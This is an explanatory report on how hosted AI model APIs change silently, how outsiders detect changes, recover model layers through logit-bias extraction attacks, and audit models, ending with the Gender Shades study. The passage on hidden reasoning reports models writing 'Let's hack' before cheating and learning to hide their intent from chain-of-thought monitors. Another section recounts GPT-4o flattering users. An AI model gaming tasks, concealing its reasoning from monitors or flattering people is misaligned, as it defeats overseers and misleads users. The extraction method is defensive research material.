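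An average can also hide changes that matter to individuals. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of those answers would have changed without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this variation for GPT-3.5's answers to opinion polls. Repeated runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions, and repeated runs of the June version on 7.0%, whereas the two versions disagreed with each other on 27%.

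The comparison used two snapshots with different names, so customers who had pinned the March version did not receive the June behaviour. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) therefore wrongly cites the coding result as a change "without any version change". But pinning only delayed the change, because OpenAI maintained snapshots for just three months at the time, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*.

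In July 2023, OpenAI employees acknowledged in a post quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project that some tasks might have got worse, although most metrics had improved. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the lack of release notes mattered more, because developers cannot build dependable software on a platform that changes without documentation.

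### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. Such an update can leave the model's weights unchanged, because a hosted model is only one part of the deployed system.

| Part of the service | What the host can change | Does a snapshot name fix it? |
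|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model further, or replace it with a smaller imitation | Yes, if the host keeps to its stated policy |
| Numerical precision | Round the weights to fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run | Not necessarily |
| System prompt | Edit the standing instructions that come before the user's text | Usually not |
| Filters | Adjust the classifiers that block requests or answers | Usually not |
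| Routing | Send a request to a different machine or model | Usually not |
| Retrieval | Alter the search results or documents that it adds to a prompt | Usually not |

Everything in the system except the weights is software. Many models often share it, and a host may have good reasons to change it for all of them at once. Some parts also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on each. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not state the precision at which it serves the same weights.

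System prompts are easy to change because the model doesn't need retraining. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Faults that users noticed first

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. At first, Anthropic could not tell these reports apart from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what it found.

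One bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

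Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The last bug arose because some calculations used 16-bit precision and others 32-bit, so two parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. An attempt to fix this exposed another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

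These faults occurred under unchanged model names, so pinning a snapshot did not protect customers. Misrouting varied widely by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules, which customers value, also made the bugs harder to find by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no direct way to check that.

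OpenAI had a different kind of failure in April 2025, when it deliberately retrained GPT-4o and misjudged the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. The April update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

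Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

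Claude Code had further trouble in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It announced this change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
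- From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt line that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

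The fault did not affect customers who called the same models through the API, so a researcher testing the API would not have found it. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model the change affects.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and were describing problems that had already attracted complaints, so nobody can use the accounts to estimate how often hosted models change without anyone noticing.

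### Watching for changes with one token

Estimating that requires monitoring many models continuously, which used to be expensive. One earlier project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. They send the prompt "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities the API returns for the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the weights shifts these numbers slightly, even if the model would still produce the same token.

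The numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because requests run on different chips and alongside other customers' requests. The method therefore compares averages. For each token i, let a_i be its mean log-probability in one batch of replies and b_i its mean in a later batch. With n different tokens in all, the test statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

The method checks whether S is too large to be chance by repeatedly shuffling all the replies together, splitting them at random into two batches and recalculating S. If the real split gives a larger S than almost every random one, the model has probably changed.

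Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, where they knew exactly what had changed. The method could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning on a single example. They measured performance as the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Their method achieved 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a statistical comparison of whole answers. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the comparison of answers.

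They then checked 189 endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Monitoring time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

This is probably an undercount. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was far above the endpoint's usual variation. An average shift of 1.0 in log-probability means that probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so smaller changes went uncounted. However, nobody confirmed the 37 changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

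None of the 37 changes occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, those endpoints would have had about six changes over their combined 6.9 years of observation. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept these models steadier than most hosts did, although the test could have missed small changes. The test did detect a change in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on Microsoft's Azure. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

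Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues found this notable because users might expect such models to be especially stable. But about four in five of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so most of the changes would have occurred at those companies even if open-weight models changed no more often than others. Downloading a model fixes its weights, but a customer who pays a host to run the same model still depends on how the host runs it.

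The method cannot identify the cause of a change, and it works only if the API returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered returned them. GPT-6 Astra does not return them, so the screening firm could not use the method on it.

### From a published evaluation to the served model

When a developer publishes safety tests, customers and regulators want to know whether the results apply to the model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the results and that model a chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence. To establish it, an outsider would need to connect the name the API returns, the version in the safety report and the usage policy that applied to that version.

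In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics including version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports. The pair relied on public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the evidence for each score.

| What an outsider could establish | Developers, out of 9 |
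|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| The developer keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| It publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| It documents a way to pin an exact snapshot | 5 |
| It lists which snapshot each alias currently denotes | 2 |
| Its changelog flags changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| Its safety report names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| Public information links a served model to its evaluation | 0 |
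| The usage policy applies to a specific model version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Six of the nine developers had terms of service that could discourage outside benchmarking.

OpenAI published about forty pages on the safety of GPT-5, with results for systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offered a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and an auditor cannot tell from the report whether that snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. But some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including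 some without safeguards. Customers also still have to trust Anthropic that the API serves the snapshot it names.

A test result for an alias such as "deepseek-chat" means little without a date, because the provider can change the model behind the name. Customers could call "deepseek-chat" without interruption from May 2024, while DeepSeek put ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, so they were not strictly silent.

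Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts (Amazon's Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate) on four criteria. Six met three of the criteria and Fireworks met two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it runs particular models.

Replicate had the strongest system for identifying versions. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so changing even one digit in a file produces a different hash. Customers can continue to call old versions by their hashes, which lets an evaluator record the hash during a test and request the same version later. Hosts can therefore offer permanent identifiers, but the customer still relies on Replicate to run the files that match the hash. Detecting a host that deliberately substitutes another model requires a different kind of test.

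One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. This uncertainty affects the ranking more than the zeros, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each zero. Meta's low score partly reflects limited access to its API during the study. The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score does not show that a company changed its models secretly or tested them badly.

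### When the host withdraws a model

A host can also remove a model. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code. OpenAI had offered Codex free as a test version for over a year. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that customers had three days' notice and that many used the model for purposes other than programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that OpenAI told customers to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI considered better at programming.

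A scientist who needs to repeat an experiment needs the original model, even if a better one is available. After protests, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI alone would decide who counted as a researcher, and that it promised access only "for a limited period of time".

In May 2023, OpenAI removed an older version of GPT-3.5. La Malfa and colleagues point out that nobody could then repeat an experiment run on it in April, so readers had to trust the original researchers' records and methods. The problem now affects a large body of work, since Dong and colleagues found that nearly half of the language-processing papers they counted from 2023 onwards used a closed model.

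Notice periods have improved since then. OpenAI now promises six months' notice before it retires generally available models, which gives a business time to find a replacement but doesn't preserve evidence. If an applicant complains a year after the screening firm rejected them, and the host has since retired the model, the firm can no longer test whether the model would have treated the same application differently with a different name on it.

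Another host sometimes keeps a model available after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock continued to serve it until August 2026. Researchers who learn of these differences can keep using a model for longer, but the second host may use other filters or settings.

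### The case for updating

Frozen models would be easier to audit, but they would also keep their faults. La Malfa and colleagues note that continuous updates let a host patch vulnerabilities quickly, and that an old version left online gives attackers a way around the patch. Chen and colleagues found that a popular jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of a set of inappropriate questions in March 2023 and 31% in June. A customer who stayed on the March version for its formatting therefore remained more vulnerable to the jailbreak.

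Updates can also improve a customer's product. Chen and colleagues tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The program gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version, largely because the March version did not follow the format the program required.

Most of these benefits do not depend on secrecy. A host can replace a filter today and record the change in a public log. It might leave out details that could help attackers, but the date alone would help a customer whose results had suddenly shifted. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring such log entries for changes to filters, system prompts, routing and similar components, and new safety tests when a model's capabilities or refusals change substantially. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a developer could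 tune a model to the tests while its behaviour changed in ways the tests did not measure.

### What customers can do

Customers can pin a snapshot and test its replacement before switching. Chishti and colleagues suggest writing down what the product needs from the model, grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and adopting a new version only if it passes every group. Each group has its own threshold, so a gain in one area can't make up for a failure in another. For a programming assistant, this checkpoint, which software engineers call a release gate, might require over 95% of database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no security violations.

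Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable between models, while structured output changed more. One function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 but failed one test the next day. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but with so few runs, randomness could explain the failure equally well. They set their thresholds by intuition and left open how a customer should choose them.

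The screening firm is in a better position if it still has its 2,000 labelled applications. It can run them through the old and new snapshots for about $60 per snapshot and compare the results for each applicant. Suppose each snapshot wrongly rejects 60 of the 400 applicants whom recruiters invited. The miss rate is 15% for both, but the new snapshot may reject 25 people whom the old one accepted and accept 25 whom the old one rejected. The firm should also run the old snapshot twice. If the two runs differ on about 40 of the 400 applicants, then 50 differences between the old and new snapshots are weak evidence of a real change.

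To detect changes behind a pinned name, the firm has to repeat the test regularly. Running all 2,000 applications every day would cost about $22,000 a year. Running a fixed sample of 50 every day would cost about $550 a year. The sample would be enough to detect a broken output format or a sudden increase in rejections, but not a rise of two or three points in the miss rate. A release gate can only block a version the firm has not yet adopted. If the host changes a filter behind the snapshot already in use, the firm can switch to another model or send the applications back to its recruiters, but it cannot restore the old filter.

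## Developers return less of what the model computes, from 2023

The cheapest way to notice a silent update uses log-probabilities, which most endpoints on OpenRouter do not return. Developers have also withdrawn or restricted other features that let customers see or steer how a model arrives at an answer, partly because detailed outputs help other people copy the model.

### Why outputs reveal a model

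A model's outputs depend on its weights, so each output carries some information about them. The textbook example is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Suppose the screening firm's old in-house model used only two inputs, years of experience (x₁) and years out of work (x₂), and the firm let anyone query it online. The model calculates

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

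p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where p is the probability of an interview. An outsider doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b, but can undo the second step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three suitable queries determine the model.

| Years of experience | Years out of work | Probability returned | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
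| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0573 | −2.8 |

The first row gives b = −2.0. Experience raises z by 0.5 a year, so w₁ = 0.5, and a year out of work lowers it by 0.8, so w₂ = −0.8. The outsider can now predict, without sending another query, that an applicant with six years of experience and one year out of work has z = 0.2 and a 55% chance. A competitor could use these three answers to stop paying for the service. An auditor could use them to learn that one year out of work cancels 1.6 years of experience, which could put parents who took leave at a disadvantage.

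With d inputs, the model has d weights plus b, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of them is redundant. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices in 2016, this would have cost less than ten cents. The price did not depend on how much data had gone into training, so a firm could spend years collecting files and still have its model copied for the same amount. For a small neural network with 2,225 weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that matched it more than 99.9% of the time.

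The obvious defence is to return only the word "interview" or "reject". Each answer then shows only which side of the threshold an application falls on, so a copier has to search for the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model from such answers, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. An auditor trying to work out the weights would face the same increase.

### One layer of a production model

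Large language models have far too many weights for anyone to solve for all of them. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover one layer exactly, apart from a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the outputs.

The last layer of a language model converts a list of internal numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In LLaMA-7B, 4,096 internal numbers become 32,000 scores, so the scores for any prompt are a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count the patterns, which gives the width of the model, and can then reconstruct the last layer. No production API returned complete sets, but some returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and offered a setting called logit bias, which makes chosen tokens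 more or less likely. Someone could combine the two to work out the remaining scores.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the results. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. OpenAI had never confirmed the widths of these models, which are 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. They did not extract it, and they deleted the data from the earlier attacks.

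An attacker would gain little from this layer alone. In LLaMA-7B, the layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer. But the width gives a clue to a model's total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width at about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries. They also showed that auditors could use the leak to detect certain kinds of model update or identify which model had produced a given output.

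OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Every defence that Carlini and colleagues considered had a drawback for somebody. Removing logit bias, for example, would affect customers who used it to keep a model's output in a required format, and adding noise to the scores would make them less useful to everyone. A milder option was to forbid customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, because the attack was ten times cheaper with both.

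Scores can also reveal information that the model has processed but left out of its output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest scores were enough to predict, better than chance, many attributes not asked about in the prompt.

### What customers can no longer see or set

Developers introduced the restrictions one at a time and for different reasons, but together they let customers see much less of what the model computes than GPT-3's customers could.

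| Feature | What an outsider could check with it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities for text the customer supplies | Whether the model had probably seen the text in training | OpenAI blocked this in 2023 |
| Log-probabilities for the answer | How close a decision was, and whether the model had changed | Some hosts return them; GPT-6 Astra does not |
| Logit bias | How the model scored tokens it did not choose | OpenAI and Google added defences in 2024 |
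| Temperature and similar settings, which control randomness | Whether a result repeats when randomness is low | Newer Claude models reject changes to them |
| Prefilled answers | How the model continues an answer it might not have started | Claude 4.6 and later models reject them |
| Fine-tuning | Whether more training brings out a hidden ability or removes a safeguard | OpenAI is phasing it out |
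| Reasoning text | Which considerations the model worked through | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary at most |

Losing log-probabilities makes a simple fairness test much more expensive. Suppose that changing the name on an application lowers the chance of "interview" from 55% to 50%. With log-probabilities, two queries would show the difference. With words alone, a tester has to send each version about 800 times before a gap of five points equals two standard errors. Those 1,600 queries would cost $48 at three cents each, for one application. (Log-probabilities would help less with a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the matter by the time the model reaches the final word.)

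The first row of the table matters for checking whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data, which would inflate a model's score. Most methods for detecting this contamination need log-probabilities, according to *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a substitute that uses only the model's text. The method tests whether the model correctly predicts the next token in a document, first with the document alone and then with similar documents placed in front. Similar documents usually help with unfamiliar text, but tend to interfere with text the model has memorised. In one example, adding similar documents corrected ten predictions and spoiled one on a patent the model had not seen, but corrected two and spoiled eleven on a patent from its training data.

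Across 11 open-weight models with known training data, this method scored 0.952 at distinguishing collections the model was trained on from ones it was not, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used log-probabilities scored 0.961. Auditors can therefore sometimes make up for information an API no longer returns. But Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory, and nobody outside the developers knows the training data well enough to check them.

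With prefilling, the customer wrote the first words of the answer and the model continued from there. The screening firm could begin with "Decision:" so that the next word had to be the verdict. A safety tester could begin an answer to a harmful request and see whether the model stopped. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its documentation for customers, shows that recent models reject prefilled answers. Several, including Fable 5.2, also reject requests that force the model to use a particular tool. Anthropic offers other ways to get output in a fixed format, which the screening firm can use instead, but they don't let the safety tester run the same test.

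### The reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). Researchers call this text a chain of thought. For a model that screens job applicants, it might include a comparison of an applicant's experience with the job description, a mention of a gap between jobs and a judgment about how much the gap matters. The model uses this text to reach its answer, so the text is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, though it is not a full record of the computation.

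OpenAI decided to show users only a summary of o1's chain of thought. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, who builds software on such models, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on o1's reasoning text. He was "not at all happy" with the decision.

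OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intentions openly, even writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that a second model monitoring the text can flag this. But if training penalises such thoughts too strongly, the reasoning model can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore wants to leave the reasoning unpolished, but it does not want users to see it in that form because it may break OpenAI's content rules.

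That is a good reason not to train the reasoning to look presentable, but a weaker reason to hide it, because a developer could publish the reasoning without training on it. But publishing it would create pressure to clean it up, since customers would complain about offensive or embarrassing passages. Showing it only to a confidential auditor would create much less of that pressure.

API customers can monitor only a model's actions and outputs, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be "far more effective". Customers also have to trust that the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look better. During some training of recent models, OpenAI accidentally let the automated graders that assigned rewards see the chains of thought, and the same thing has happened at Anthropic. The AI safety group Redwood Research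 discussed the evidence with OpenAI staff, and its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's account of the episode. A customer reading summaries of the reasoning could not have discovered the mistake.

### Current practice

OpenAI has shown somewhat more of its models' reasoning since o1. In February 2025 it began to show a fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text, as Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reported. As of late 2026, OpenAI returns a summary of the reasoning only if customers ask for one, and for its latest models they may first have to verify their organisation.

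Anthropic now returns less of its models' reasoning by default than it used to. By October 2025, its Claude 4 models returned a summary of their reasoning by default, which Anthropic described as keeping the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Its newer models return an empty field unless the customer requests the summary, and no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary. If a customer asks Fable 5.2 to set out its internal reasoning in the answer, the API may refuse the request and label it "reasoning_extraction". Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning but hides the full text.

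Reasoning summaries are an unreliable record because they are sometimes missing. A reply in the OpenAI customer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* describes occasional empty summaries as expected. In mid-2026, users of OpenAI's programming tool reported in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that summaries had disappeared, although the changelog had not announced a removal.

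OpenAI and Anthropic can also return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from it. The screening firm could therefore store the reasoning behind every rejection without being able to read any of it. An applicant's lawyer who obtained the files would need the developer's help to decrypt them.

### Whether anyone can check the bill

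Hosts charge for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output. The three-cent estimate for the screening firm was based on 300 generated tokens, nearly all of them reasoning, since the answer is one word. If the model reasoned for 3,000 tokens, the decision would cost 16.5 cents. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. The API reports how many tokens the model used, but the customer cannot count them to check the number.

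In July 2026, a customer who runs chess games between language models posted a complaint on OpenAI's forum under the title *Gpt-5.6*. For one move, the API reported 21,064 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of four characters, but 466,818 output tokens in total. At $15 per million tokens, the move cost about $7.00 instead of 32 cents. The customer calculated that, over 710 calls, OpenAI had charged about $320 for roughly $36 of output. The totals matched the customer's bill to a tenth of a cent.

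Another customer limited a request to 16,384 tokens. The model stopped at exactly that number of reasoning tokens, but the usage report listed 273,250 output tokens. The two customers concluded that the system seemed to add the running total again each time the model finished a block of reasoning, so longer reasoning inflated the bill disproportionately. OpenAI staff asked for details and escalated the report.

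The customers found the discrepancy because the API reported two counts that should have agreed. If OpenAI's system had inflated both by the same factor, they would have matched. Timing provides a rough independent check. The call lasted 226 seconds, so producing 466,818 tokens would have required about 2,000 tokens a second, whereas the smaller counts implied 60 to 92 a second on every call. A twentyfold error stands out, but an overcharge of 10% would fall within the normal variation. Even with an accurate count, the customer could not tell whether the model needed that much reasoning.

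### Distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another using the other model's answers, without needing its weights. Written reasoning is better training material than answers alone because it shows each step. OpenAI now removes stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or organisation partway through a conversation, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

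American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese models without seeing the Chinese companies' training data or the American hosts' logs.

Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but cannot prevent it, because a host has to return answers to stay in business. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs added much to the threat already posed by distillation. The case for withholding log-probabilities is therefore weaker than that for hiding reasoning, at least when the worry is that a rival will reproduce a model's abilities.

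### Separating auditors from copiers

An auditor and someone trying to copy a model can both use detailed information about how the model reaches its answers, but they often need very different amounts of it. An hourly check for silent updates costs about 14 cents a year, and Lau and colleagues used at most 3,200 calls for each test of a commercial model. Finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo took up to 40 million queries. A host could give each customer a small daily allowance of log-probabilities, which would be enough for monitoring but far too little for extraction.

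Carlini and colleagues see problems with a similar limit. A copier could spread the queries over many accounts, and to catch this, a host would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, which endangers their privacy. An allowance would also not protect a model as small as the two-input example, which can be copied from three answers. Still, spreading 40 million queries over accounts limited to 100 each would take 400,000 accounts, so a limit could make large models much harder to extract.

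Small allowances work less well for reasoning text, because even a few thousand worked solutions could be useful for training. The usual proposal is to give vetted researchers more reasoning text than ordinary customers get, under a contract that forbids copying. Developers already treat customers differently. OpenAI verifies organisations, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that only approved customers may use Mythos 5.1. Extending this to researchers would depend more on developers deciding to do it than on new technology.

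When developers vet researchers themselves, a researcher who hopes to keep access has a reason to avoid displeasing them. Carlini and colleagues tested only the five production models for which they could get permission in advance, and left out a result at OpenAI's request. Readers without access also cannot repeat the work. Having an independent body do the vetting would reduce the pressure on researchers, and giving several competing teams the same access would let them repeat one another's work.

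*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an auditor deep access to each model only once. Before release, a trusted auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour a secret set of words in its reasoning summaries. Afterwards, the auditor can count those words in any published summary to judge whether it came from the advertised model, without seeing weights, logs or hidden reasoning. The developer has to cooperate, and heavy rewriting of the summary can weaken the signal. The check also verifies only the source of the summary. At a company like Anthropic, where a separate model writes the summaries, the secret words could appear even if the answer came from a different model than the one advertised.

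## Whether queries alone are enough for an audit, from 2024

An API customer who receives no probabilities or reasoning can still choose inputs and check the outputs. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether this is enough for an audit. The best evidence that it sometimes is enough predates the dispute and comes from services that classified photographs of faces.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each sold an API that took a photograph of a face and returned "male" or "female". None published its accuracy on the usual tests of this task or described its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, measured accuracy themselves.

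Existing collections of test photographs could easily hide errors on darker-skinned faces, because 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker and the rest as lighter. The table shows the share of faces each service misclassified.

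| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, but darker women made up 21% of the sample and about 70% of the errors. Poor photographs could have explained some of this, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and made no errors on the other South African portraits.

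The companies received the results in December 2017, and the published study named them in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. IBM had reported 3.5% on its own imitation of the test, but it had counted only the answers its model gave with more than 99% confidence. Outsiders could run the test themselves, so they did not have to accept IBM's way of counting.

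Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies left out of the first audit. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, rates similar to those of the companies named in that audit a year earlier. This suggests that the publicity prompted the repairs, although nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The repairs also applied to only one task. When the US standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

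### Why queries were enough for that audit

The services could give only two answers, and the auditors knew the right one for every photograph. The auditors also compared only four groups, each with enough people. For the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, the sampling error on IBM's result was about six percentage points either way, which is small compared with a gap of 34 points.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine from their audit what caused the errors. The training data might have contained too few darker-skinned women, or the companies might have set a poor threshold between "male" and "female". The researchers could not try other thresholds because the APIs returned only a label and, in IBM's case, a confidence score. The companies had everything they needed to find the cause, so this audit only had to show them that the problem existed.

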